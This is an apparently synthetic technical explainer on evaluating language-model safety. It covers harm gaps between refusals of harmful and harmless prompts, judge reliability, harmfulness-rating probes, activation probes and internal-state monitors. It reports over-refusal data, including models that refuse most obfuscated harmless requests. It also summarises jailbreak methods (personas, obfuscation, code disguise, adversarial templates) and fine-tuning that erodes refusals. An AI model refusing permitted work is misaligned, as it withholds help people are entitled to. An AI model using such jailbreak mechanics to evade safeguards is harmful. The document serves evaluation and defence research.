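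Classifiers can disagree about whether a change made a model safer. In one test in *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a safety method lowered the attack success rate from 51.7% to 42.7% according to the HarmBench classifier, but WildGuard's harmfulness rate for the same responses rose from 66.0% to 69.0%. A three-point rise could be noise in a sample of about 300 responses, but WildGuard's result doesn't support the nine-point improvement.

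Harmful details can also appear in a response that sounds cautious. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) therefore used a judge to rate both whether the model refused and how specific and usable any harmful content was. It found no usable harmful content in responses labelled as refusals. This finding is less reassuring because the paper's instructions defined a refusal partly as a response that does not provide the harmful content.

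### Why the test needs harmless prompts

A model that declines everything scores 100% on a test made up only of harmful prompts. To see whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues gave four open models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and 100 harmless requests on the same themes. They sent each request in plain text and then in an obfuscated form, of the kind used to test whether safety training still works when a request looks unusual. For each form they calculated a harm gap:

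harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: gap | Obfuscated: harmful refused | Obfuscated: harmless refused | Obfuscated: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
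| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

The models refused obfuscated harmful requests at similar rates, with Llama's the highest. But Llama refused obfuscated harmless requests just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on harm. Qwen's refusals still separated many of the harmful requests from the harmless ones. In plain text, Mistral almost never refused a harmless request but answered most harmful ones. The difference between the two refusal rates does not show whether a model refuses too many harmless requests or answers too many harmful ones, so a report needs both rates.

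The judge in this study also counted a response as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. Two other models checked a sample and put 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals in that category. Leaving out the repetitions barely changed the harm gaps in the table, but many of these "refusals" may reflect confusion rather than a decision to decline.

A test that uses only harmful prompts can also miss an improvement and show only a small decline in safety. Tülu's developers published versions of the model from three successive stages of fine-tuning. In plain text, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% in the first version to 96% in the last, while refusals of harmless requests fell from 45% to 16%.

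A refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts are used. XSTest, a widely used set, contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. They are useful for finding over-refusal but are a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore also tests the open model Beam on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Beam refused 2.3% of them, steered away from the request in another 1.1% and asked for clarification in 1.1%. Its refusal rate was within the range of the other open models tested (2.1% to 4.3%), although it had answered harmless requests on safety-related subjects less often than they had. Some of the WildChat prompts may be harmful, so the ideal refusal rate on this set is not zero.

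Even with both rates, researchers cannot tell why a harm gap closes. Obfuscation may damage the model's representation of harm, or it may only stop the model from using that representation to refuse. The two faults need different repairs, as with the low-resource languages, but Zhang and colleagues note that "Refusal rates cannot tell them apart".

They tried to settle the question with an activation probe fitted to the plain-text requests. It separated obfuscated versions of the same requests almost perfectly, but it could have done so by recognising individual requests instead of harm. On requests left out of the fitting, its score fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, below its performance on plain text. This may mean that the representation was damaged, but the researchers considered the evidence too weak and withdrew the result.

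### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model can settle on refusal while it is still writing its reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this in four open models with 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt, they generated five reasoning texts and five answers from each text, then scored every answer for compliance from 0 to 1. In all four models, scores varied much less among answers that followed the same reasoning text than among answers that followed different ones. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within one reasoning text was only 0.003, although this model also refused most consistently overall.

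The first sentence of a model's reasoning can be enough to change the outcome. On a prompt about identity theft, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on another model's reasoning scored 0.00 over 15 attempts when its reasoning began with a statement that someone was asking for this information, and 0.98 when it began as the model's own attempt to work out how the crime might happen. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, so most prompts will not be this sensitive.

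A refusal rate for a reasoning model should come from several independent reasoning texts. If the reasoning completely determines whether the model refuses, 25 answers from five texts contain no more information about refusal than one answer from each text. Evaluators also need to state which part of the output they score. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave their evaluator only the prompt and the final answer. Under this method, a model that worked through harmful details in its reasoning and then declined would count as having refused, even if the user could read the reasoning.

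Long reasoning can also use up the space allowed for a reply. When Shi and colleagues tested the unedited GLM model on harmless prompts, five of its 100 replies were refusals and 21 stopped before they were complete. They counted the unfinished replies separately. Counting them as refusals would have raised the over-refusal rate from 5% to 26%.

### What a refusal rate should state

Evaluators who report a refusal rate should identify the harmful prompts and say how they selected them. The unedited GLM model refused at least 92% of the prompts in six harmful sets but only 51% in a seventh, ForbiddenQuestions, where many questions are sensitive without being harmful. Evaluators should also identify the judge, its instructions and how well its judgments match people's on similar responses. They should give the refusal rate on a named set of harmless prompts, scored the same way.

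The sampling settings matter because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt with five random seeds. At temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable token, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed between refusal and compliance, depending on the model. At temperature 1, which allows more randomness, 12% to 24% did. Some of these changes came from the judge rather than the model.

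When a test is rerun, changes in opposite directions partly cancel, so the overall rate varies less than the result for any one prompt. *SafeStart* (2026) reran unchanged models with the prompts in a different order, and the attack success rate changed by at most 2.75 percentage points. A two-point difference between models tested once each may therefore be only run-to-run variation.

Finally, a refusal rate should come with a measure of uncertainty. For a simple rate, the Wilson interval works even near 0% or 100%. If a model refuses all n prompts, the 95% interval runs from n ÷ (n + 3.84) to 100%, so 50 refusals out of 50 are compatible with a true rate as low as 92.9%. When two versions of a model receive the same prompts, the prompts whose outcome changed provide the useful evidence of a difference. On the obfuscated harmful requests, Tülu's refusal rate fell from 99% to 94% between the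 first and last stages of fine-tuning, because five refusals became answers and no answers became refusals. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, so this is weak evidence of a real fall.

Zhang and colleagues found that, in plain text, Tülu 3 refused 95 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests (95% interval 89% to 98%) and 16 of 100 harmless requests on the same themes (95% interval 10% to 24%). The model had no system prompt, always chose the most probable token and could write up to 512 tokens. GPT-5-mini judged the responses, with instructions to count repetition and irrelevant answers as refusals.

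## How is a harmfulness-rating probe run alongside a refusal test?

A researcher gives the model each prompt twice, once as an ordinary request to see whether it refuses, and once inside a question asking it to rate how harmful the request is. Running both tests before and after a change to the model shows whether refusal, harm recognition or both have changed. The closest published protocol is the two-step test in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, which compared four models but did not test any of them before and after a change.

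### Choosing the prompts

The test needs harmful, harmless and borderline prompts. Harmless prompts are most useful when they resemble the harmful ones in topic and wording, because a model could otherwise tell the two groups apart by subject alone. Zhang and colleagues used JailbreakBench for this reason. Reblitz-Richardson wrote closer matches, such as a request about making a toxin at home paired with one about storing cleaning chemicals safely at home. The set should also include everyday requests, which make up most of what users send.

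Reblitz-Richardson's "severity ladder" is a good template for borderline prompts. It has five levels, which keep the task and wording as similar as possible while the user's intent becomes steadily worse. At the lowest level, the user wants help with a monthly budget. At the next, they want to move money between their own accounts to avoid a bank fee. If a model's harmfulness ratings rise with each level, the model is responding to more than the subject of money.

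Several people should rate each prompt, on the same scale as the model and without seeing the model's ratings. Their median rating becomes the prompt's label, and their disagreement shows which prompts are borderline. Researchers can misjudge this when they assign harm levels themselves. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, sorted in advance into five levels of harm. The models refused only 0.3% of the requests at level 3, the intended borderline level, and 57% of those at level 4. Almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. A small pilot would have shown that the refusal boundary was higher than the labels suggested.

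The researcher should set aside some prompts for choosing the question's wording and the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" ratings. If the researcher also uses these prompts for the final results, the results will look better than they should.

### Asking for a response and a rating

For the refusal test, each prompt goes to the model in a new conversation, as a user would send it. The same judge, with the same instructions, must then label every model's responses.

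The refusal test needs more than two labels. Wang and colleagues used a scheme that counts usable harmful help as compliance even if the response also contains a warning or a phrase of refusal, or stops early. Responses that merely repeat the request have their own label, as do those the judge cannot classify. The scheme also divides harmful help by whether the response openly acknowledges the harm. It is useful to record this next to the rating because a model may rate the bank email 8 out of 9 and then write it without acknowledging the harm. Wang and colleagues caution that the label describes only the answer's text, so a missing acknowledgement does not mean that the model failed to recognise the harm.

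To get the rating, the tester puts the prompt in another new conversation, set off by quotation marks or another clear boundary, asks how harmful the request is, and tells the model to answer with one digit. If the model had already refused the request in the same conversation, it may give a high rating that is consistent with the refusal. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* kept the rating separate from the response, but asked for it together with a prediction of whether the model would refuse. Predicting a refusal might also raise the rating, so asking for the rating alone is safer.

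### Turning probabilities into a rating

If the researcher can read the model's token probabilities, one pass gives the whole distribution of ratings. Because the model may also begin its reply with a word, the researcher divides the expected rating by the total probability of the ten digits:

rescaled rating = [0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)] ÷ [p(0) + p(1) + … + p(9)]

Suppose a model rating the bank email gives probability 0.45 to the digit 8, 0.30 to 9 and the remaining 0.25 to words such as "I". The probability-weighted sum of the digits is 6.3, which looks like a moderate rating even though the model gave no probability to any digit below 8. Dividing by 0.75, the total probability on digits, gives 8.4.

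The missing 0.25 belongs in the report because a rescaled rating describes only the replies that begin with a digit. The rating means little if the digits received 2% of the probability. The researcher can set a minimum for the digits' total probability in advance, perhaps 90%, and treat prompts below it as having no direct rating.

Some models split numbers into single digits, so on a scale from 0 to 10 the token "1" could be a rating of 1 or the start of a 10. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids this problem. Some models also have separate tokens for a digit with and without a space before it, so the researcher has to add the two probabilities.

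First-token probabilities cannot be used when a model reasons before giving a rating, and many commercial services do not reveal them. In these cases the researcher has to sample ratings. Each sample from a reasoning model needs its own reasoning text, as in a refusal test. If a model's ratings of one prompt have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of ten samples has a standard error of about 0.5, which is too imprecise for a single prompt but adequate for an average over hundreds of prompts.

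Sampling is also the fallback when a model declines to rate a request. If the model still declines, the researcher should record "no rating" as a separate result. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the software stored a missing measurement as "false", so a failure of the test looked like a failure of the model. They changed the software to store three values.

### Adding a control model

Any further training can change how a model uses numbers or follows instructions. To measure this effect, the researcher fine-tunes another copy of the original model on harmless data, with about the same amount of training, and gives it the same prompts. The rating experiment by Russinovich and colleagues did not include this control.

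Suppose the average rating of harmful prompts falls by 2.0 points in the changed model and by 0.5 in the control. Ordinary fine-tuning could account for about a quarter of the changed model's drop. The researcher also has to check the control's refusal rate, because fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals too. If the control refuses much less often than before, subtracting its result would remove part of the effect under study.

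A direct edit to the weights involves no training, so it needs a different control, usually an edit of the same size in a random direction.

### Analysing the ratings

The analysis starts by subtracting the original model's rating of each prompt from the changed model's rating. This removes the variation between mild and severe prompts. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 in both models and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval for the average change across 100 prompts is about ±0.3 points. Treating the two sets of ratings as unrelated would widen it to about ±0.55.

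A bootstrap gives such an interval without assuming that the differences follow a bell curve. The researcher draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Both models' results for a prompt must stay together in every draw. If the test includes paraphrases, the researcher should draw whole families of them, because versions of the same request are not independent. Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 paired draws to compare two stages of Tülu's training on obfuscated prompts. The harm gap had risen by 26 percentage points, with an interval from 14 to 38.

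Discrimination is measured with the AUROC, which uses both harmful and harmless prompts. It is the share of all harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt is rated higher, with a tie counting as half. Suppose four harmful prompts are rated 9, 9, 8 and 5, and four harmless ones are rated 1, 2, 5 and 6. The harmful prompts rated 9, 9 and 8 are each higher than all four harmless prompts, which gives 12 pairs. The harmful prompt rated 5 is higher than two, ties with one and is lower than one, which adds 2.5. The AUROC is 14.5 ÷ 16 = 0.91. The same bootstrap gives an interval for the change in AUROC if each draw is used to score both models.

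The researcher should also report the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of harmful prompts rated above a cut-off that only 1% of harmless prompts exceed. In Llorente-Saguer's study, two methods of fitting a harm direction differed by only 0.007 in average AUROC, but at 1% false positives one caught 79.7% of harmful prompts and the other 70.6%. A safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30%.

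This measure needs many harmless prompts. With 100 of them, a single unusual prompt determines the cut-off, and the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.2% to 5.4%. With 1,000, ten prompts lie above the cut-off, and the range narrows to about 0.5–1.8%.

### One hundred harmful prompts

A rating-by-refusal table combines the results of the harmfulness-rating probe and the refusal test. To build one, the researcher uses the prompts set aside earlier to choose a cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" ratings. In this invented example, both models receive the same 100 harmful prompts, and every prompt gets a rating.

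| | Original: refused | Original: answered | Changed: refused | Changed: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated harmful | 90 | 6 | 8 | 72 |
| Rated harmless | 1 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 8 | 92 |

Refusal falls from 91% to 8%. Recognition, here the share of harmful prompts that a model rates as harmful, falls from 96% (90 + 6) to 80% (8 + 72). The changed model answers 92 of the prompts, but when asked, it still rates 72 of those as harmful.

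By a rough calculation, lower recognition could explain only a little of the lost refusal. The original model refused 90 of the 96 prompts it rated harmful, or 94%. At that rate, the changed model would have refused 75 of the 80 prompts it rates harmful. It might also have refused a few of the other 20, since the original refused one of the four it rated harmless. Lower recognition alone would therefore have reduced refusals from 91 to between 75 and 80. They actually fell to 8, so most of the drop must come from a weaker link between rating and response. This arithmetic doesn't prove a cause, because a model's refusals may not depend on the judgement it reports.

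The 80% is an estimate from 100 prompts, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 71% to 87%. The interval for the original 96% is 90% to 98%. The interval for the 16-point fall depends on how many prompts changed sides, which the table does not show. At least 16 prompts must have gone from "harmful" to "harmless", and as many as 20 could have if all four that the original model rated harmless went the other way. The interval for the fall is about 9 to 23 points if 16 prompts went from "harmful" to "harmless", and 7 to 25 if 20 did. A researcher should therefore publish the results for each prompt as well as the totals. Zhang and colleagues had kept individual results for only one of their three conditions, so they had to report wider intervals than their design required.

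None of these figures shows how well the changed model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose the researcher adds 100 harmless prompts, and the original model rates five of them harmful. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* uses a measure called d′ (d-prime) to separate a model's sensitivity from its general tendency to say yes. The paper applied it to predictions of refusal, but it suits ratings equally well:

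d′ = z(share of harmful prompts rated harmful) − z(share of harmless prompts rated harmful)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes about 2. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell the groups apart. The original model's d′ is 3.4. The table gives three possible results for the changed model, all with 80% recognition.

| Harmless prompts rated harmful by the changed model | d′ | Likely meaning |
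|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 3.2 | The model mostly sets a higher bar for "harmful" |
| 5 of 100 | 2.5 | The model separates the groups less well |
| 80 of 100 | 0 | The ratings no longer distinguish harmful from harmless |

The tests in the first two rows are so small that the same model could easily score one in 100 on one run and five in 100 on another. It would take about 1,000 harmless prompts to distinguish these two rates.

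The harmless prompts need their own rating-by-refusal table. It would show, for example, whether a model refuses the question about killing the lights because it rates the question as harmful, or despite rating it low.

The cut-off affects every cell, so the researcher should make a second version of the table that gives each model its own cut-off, chosen so that all models have the same false-positive rate. If the changed model's recognition returns to 96% there, its ratings have shifted but it can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

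### Do model ratings match human judgements?

Models' harmfulness ratings match people's more closely in how they rank texts than in how harmful they rate each text. The most detailed evidence is from *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which compared nine models with human raters on social media comments. People had already rated the comments on ten items, from disrespect to calls for genocide. A scale built only from the models' ratings put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916, where 1 would be identical order.

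The levels differed. Sachdeva and Boudol used a Rasch model, a statistical method that separates how hateful a comment is from how high a bar the rater sets:

log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring answers = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the item − the rater's bar − threshold for that answer

The models and people had different thresholds. Across 33 models, more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds, with a correlation of 0.52. The same method could compare the original and changed versions of a model as two raters. If the two versions differed only in their thresholds, the change would be a rating shift.

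Sachdeva and Boudol also found that the models did not always treat the answer options as evenly spaced. On the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, so "strongly agree" did not reliably require a more hateful comment than "agree". The models still agreed well with one another on the violence item. In a harmfulness-rating probe, the step from 6 to 7 may likewise not equal the step from 7 to 8, which is a good reason to rely more on AUROC, which uses only the order of the ratings, than on average ratings.

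People and models agree less when the harm is less obvious. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compared how 247 people in the United Kingdom and 23 models judged whether associations from model-written stories, such as one between being Jewish and working in finance, reinforced harmful stereotypes. About eight people judged each association, and the rank correlation between people and models was 0.62. Models from different companies differed from people in similar ways. They underestimated harm in stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income, and overestimated it in stereotypes about gender. Le Jeune and colleagues note that gender has long been a focus of safety training. A test set with many prompts from one category could therefore make a model's judgement look better or worse than it is.

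Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity scores with two annotators' judgements on 100 mental health conversations. They agreed on whether a conversation was harmful in 77.9% to 86.8% of cases, depending on the comparison, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. At those values, chance alone would have produced agreement in more than 60% of cases, presumably because most of the conversations were harmful. A researcher who checks a model's ratings against human labels should use a balanced set or report a measure that corrects for chance.

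Agreement among models can't replace human labels. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) had three large models rate the harmfulness of smaller models' outputs. Their ratings agreed with one another but not with those of students or experts. Those models are now old, and the newer results on hate speech are much better.

These studies concern comments, stereotypes, conversations and model outputs, and none of them tested ratings of requests a user might send to a chatbot. The researcher should therefore check each model's ratings against the human labels in the test set by calculating the rank correlation between them. If the original model's ratings match the labels poorly, a later change in those ratings is weak evidence of a change in harm recognition.

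### How stable is the number?

The choice of scale affects the rating. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. They compared scales that differed in only one feature, such as the number of points or whether negative numbers were allowed. Changing one feature moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average (0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 9) and moved about 20% of the texts into a different third of the scale. Toxicity, the measure closest to harmfulness, was the least stable, with 29% to 40% of texts moving into a different third.

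This is a serious problem when comparing ratings from studies that used different scales. It matters less in a before-and-after test, because both versions of the model use the same scale and much of the effect should cancel out. Some of it may remain, since changing the model could also change how it responds to the scale. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to repeat their main analysis on at least one other scale. For a quality like toxicity, which runs from absent to extreme, they recommend a scale without negative numbers, with the lowest point meaning "absent".

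A scale from 0 to 5 is a sensible second choice. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and found that models' ratings matched people's best on the 0 to 5 scale. Ratings on this scale are also single digits, so the calculation from token probabilities works the same way.

Scale direction can be tested directly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on a scale while keeping the descriptions, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst quality. They then converted the answers back. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 9, with 0 now meaning "extremely harmful", the conversion would be:

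converted rating = 9 − reversed rating

A model that follows the descriptions should give the same converted rating when the scale is reversed. But models can give different ratings when asked the same question twice, even at temperature 0. Kim and colleagues therefore compared agreement between the two scale directions with agreement between two identical runs, which ranged from 64% to 98%. Reversing the scale caused extra disagreement in 34 of 35 combinations of model and test set, although in some it was very small.

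The repeat run can change the conclusion. On one set of summaries, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 looked equally robust because their ratings stayed the same after the reversal 80.8% and 81.9% of the time. But when the ratings were simply repeated, they matched 97.7% of the time for Gemma 4 and only 86.2% for GPT-5.4. The reversal therefore lowered consistency by about 17 percentage points for Gemma 4 and about 4 for GPT-5.4. These models were mostly judging text quality, so the size of the effect may be different for harm.

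In a before-and-after test, the reversed scale helps explain a fall in ratings. If the changed model has only become more likely to output small digits, its ratings will fall on the usual scale, but those from the reversed scale will rise once converted to the usual one. If it judges the prompts to be less harmful, both will fall. Kim and colleagues recommend averaging the two directions to reduce dependence on either one. Researchers should also report the two results separately, because the average would hide this difference.

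Ratings also vary with the wording of the prompt, and it is less clear how to reduce this variation. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions made ratings steadier across different prompts but barely improved the models' ability to tell good texts from bad. Jo and colleagues found that a detailed rubric did not make ratings steadier across scales. The two results are compatible because instructions can clarify what the model should judge without determining how it turns that judgement into a number.

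The method of reading the answer may also contribute to sensitivity to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes a dispute in which some researchers argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring token probabilities and matching answers too rigidly. To check this, a researcher can sample written ratings for part of the test set and compare them with the ratings calculated from probabilities. The main comparison should use at least three wordings of the question. If ratings fall by 2 points with one wording and by 0.2 with another, their average would be misleading.

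### Shortcuts, missing ratings and familiar prompts

A model, or a probe fitted to it, can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by their surface features, without detecting harm. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from every prompt so that it could not serve as a cue, and Zhang and colleagues found that prompt length alone partly separated their two groups. An easy check is to build a classifier that uses only length, punctuation and a list of alarming words. If its AUROC is 0.90, an AUROC of 0.92 from the model's ratings is weak evidence that the model detects harm.

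Matched pairs, each containing a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic, help detect whether a model is rating the topic instead of the harm. The researcher can count how often the harmful request in each pair gets the higher rating. A model that rates every request about an employer's money as harmful will score well if the harmless prompts are about cooking, but no better than chance on matched pairs.

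Ratings can also bunch together. If the original model gives nearly every harmful prompt a 9, its ratings can only fall, and random variation in the changed model will look like a loss of recognition. Severe and mild prompts also receive the same number, so the test cannot show whether the model distinguishes them. Expected ratings help a little, and including mild and borderline prompts helps more. The researcher should plot the full distribution for each model, since an average of 6 could mean that every prompt received a 6 or that two-thirds received a 9 and the rest a 0.

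Quoting a harmful request in the rating question can trigger a refusal, which biases the comparison between models. Suppose the original model refuses to rate the 20 most dangerous of 100 prompts, gives the other 80 an average of 7.5, and would have given the missing ones a 9. The changed model rates all 100 as the original would have, so its average is 7.8. Its ratings appear to have risen by 0.3, although no judgement has changed. Comparing only the 80 prompts that both models rated removes this error, but it leaves out the most dangerous prompts.

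Supplying the opening words of the reply, such as "Rating:", usually makes a model give a number. Orgad and colleagues did something similar with some of their models. A researcher who does this for one model should use the same opening words for all the others. An edited model may carry out the quoted request instead of rating it. That response belongs in the "no rating" group, and the researcher should report separately how often it happens.

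A model may have seen the test prompts in training. AdvBench and similar sets have been public for years, often under names that identify the prompts as harmful, so a high rating may come partly from memory. The problem is worse if the fine-tuning used prompts from the same set, because ratings may then fall only on prompts like those in the training data. The researcher should search the fine-tuning data for test prompts and close paraphrases, and write some new prompts that have never been online. If ratings fall by 3 points on the public prompts but by 0.5 on new ones of similar severity, a researcher who used only the public set would greatly overestimate how broad the change is.

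### When to add an activation probe

An activation probe is most useful when the model's ratings have become less accurate or when the model refuses to give any. The probe can help distinguish weaker recognition of harm from a change in what the model reports, if the researcher has access to the internal states of both models.

A simple probe should not replace the ratings. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* defines harmfulness recognition as the ability of such a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. By that definition, a model could recognise harm perfectly and still rate every harmful request 0.

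The researcher should run the probe in two ways. A transferred probe uses the direction and cut-off fitted to the original model, and shows whether the signal is still in the same place, which matters because later parts of the network may depend on it being there. A refitted probe uses a new direction fitted to the changed model, and shows whether the information is still present in any form a simple probe can read.

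| Transferred probe | Refitted probe | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal is intact, so lower ratings probably arise later in the network |
| Fails | Works | The signal has moved, or its level has changed |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone from this layer and position, or is no longer in a simple form |
| Works | Fails | The refitting probably went wrong, perhaps from too few examples |

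A researcher who uses only a transferred probe could mistake a signal that has moved for one that has disappeared. Llorente-Saguer's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models illustrates this risk with Gemma 3. Using only a refitted probe would hide the move, which might explain why the model's ratings or refusals changed. A transferred probe can also fail just because all the scores have shifted past the old cut-off. Reporting the AUROC for both probes reveals this case, because the AUROC does not depend on a cut-off.

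Both probes need the same prompts and the same method. Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chose the layer with another 50 of each, and tested on the rest, including three collections not used for fitting. Both probes should also read the same token positions. It is best to use more than one, because readings at the end of the template, which Zhao and colleagues linked mainly to refusal, can be misleading after refusal is removed.

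A common control is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) did this with a probe that sorted harmful prompts into ten categories of harm. The average AUROC was 0.937 with the correct labels and 0.497 with shuffled ones, so the probe had not just fitted noise. But shuffling does not rule out shortcuts. If harmful prompts are longer than harmless ones, a probe that uses only length will do well with the correct labels and fail with shuffled ones, as a good probe would. Zhang and colleagues list this among the faults they found in their own methods, along with a probe that had learned to recognise individual prompts. The probe therefore needs to be compared with length and punctuation, as the ratings are, and its test set must exclude the prompts used for fitting and any plain or reworded versions of them.

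## Should a release report harm recognition as well as safety and utility?

A developer who releases a changed model should report harm recognition along with refusal and utility. Two models can refuse equally often and do equally well on general benchmarks even though only one can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same chat model for office work. Both versions write the bank email, refuse 8% of harmful requests and score 76 on general benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 9, Model A rates harmful requests 6 on average and harmless ones 1. Model B also rates harmful requests 6, but it rates harmless ones 4.5. The two-point fall in Gemma's ratings would be consistent with either model.

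Nobody appears to have published a pair matched this closely. The nearest case involves guard models, which are language models that screen another model's input or output. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples, then tested each on 20 harmful prompts. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5% and Granite Guardian's from 85% to 0%, so afterwards neither refused more than one prompt. They also divided the distance between the average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts by the spread within the two groups. This ratio barely changed in WildGuard, from 0.97 to 1.01, but fell to zero in Granite Guardian.

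The case has weaknesses. The sample is tiny, refusals were identified by keyword search, and a reading of exactly zero can also come from a faulty run. Granite Guardian's answers had also become incoherent, so a utility test would probably have exposed the damage. Still, the result contrasts with the DataShield study, where Llama 3's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts stayed distinct after harmless fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues attributed the lost safety to a stronger tendency to comply. We therefore can't assume that harmless fine-tuning will either preserve or destroy harm recognition.

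### Monitors that read internal states

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor the model's internal states for signs of harm. Zhao and colleagues proposed doing this with their detector, which flags positive harmfulness scores and which they called Latent Guard. Setting it up takes 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It needs no second model and produces a result before the reply begins.

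They compared it with the 8-billion-parameter classifier Llama Guard 3. The test used only prompts that the protected model had handled wrongly. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each guard labelled correctly.

| Prompts | Llama 2: Llama Guard | Llama 2: Latent Guard | Llama 3: Llama Guard | Llama 3: Latent Guard | Qwen2: Llama Guard | Qwen2: Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
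| Harmful, with appended text | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 91.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Harmful, persuasively reworded | 0.0 | 41.6 | 6.8 | 65.0 | 17.8 | 75.0 |
| Harmful, in adversarial templates | 76.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 53.5 |
| Harmful, answered without an attack | 45.5 | 93.9 | 37.3 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 54.6 |
| Harmless, but refused | 84.4 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 91.6 |

Latent Guard does better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and ties in one. It does worse on appended text in Llama 3, on templates in Qwen2 (by 38 percentage points) and on the harmful requests that Qwen2 answered without any attack. The choice of prompts probably lowers its scores, because a model likely missed the harm in many of the requests it wrongly answered. But the table's only harmless prompts are ones the models had refused, so the comparison doesn't measure the false-alarm rate for everyday requests.

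This kind of monitor relies on the same model that is supposed to refuse, so a change that damages recognition can disable both the monitor and refusal at once. Latent Guard's scores held up in the fine-tuning attack that Zhao and colleagues tried, but it would presumably fail on a model whose states had collapsed as Granite Guardian's did. The operator cannot tell from a refusal rate whether the model's states are intact or have collapsed.

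### Models as judges

Developers and researchers also rely on language models to decide what is harmful. For instance, *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) used an ordinary Llama 3.1 chat model to score whether attacks on other models had worked. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total compute to safety reasoning in recent launches.

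A model with damaged harm recognition is a bad judge, and its utility scores may not show this. The Qwen model that Orgad and colleagues pruned aggressively still answered trivia questions nearly as well as before, but a team using it to label other models' outputs for harm would get labels close to guesses. The models that Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful material misgraded other models' answers in the same way as their own, so having them check their own drafts before sending them would not have helped much.

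### Tying refusal back to recognition

Harm recognition matters most to a developer who wants to restore a model's refusals. *HARC* (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, July 2026) describes a fine-tuning method that trains a model's harm signal and refusal signal to rise together. The method uses the harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and the refusal direction from the end of the template, plus a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply.

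The second pair comes from an analysis of jailbreaks on Llama 3.1. Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harm signal high and lowered the refusal signal. Requests reworded by another model lowered the harm signal instead, and requests disguised as computer code lowered both. Once the model was writing its harmful answer, the harm signal returned to its usual strength for the persona and reworded prompts, and partly recovered for the code prompts. This may overstate the recovery somewhat, because the researchers measured the signal at whichever reply token gave each kind of prompt its peak. The result still suggests that checking the draft answer could catch requests that a check on the prompt misses.

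For training, the method measures the cosine between the model's internal state and each direction. On a harmful request, it penalises the model whenever either cosine is below a margin m:

penalty = max(0, m − harm cosine) + max(0, m − refusal cosine)

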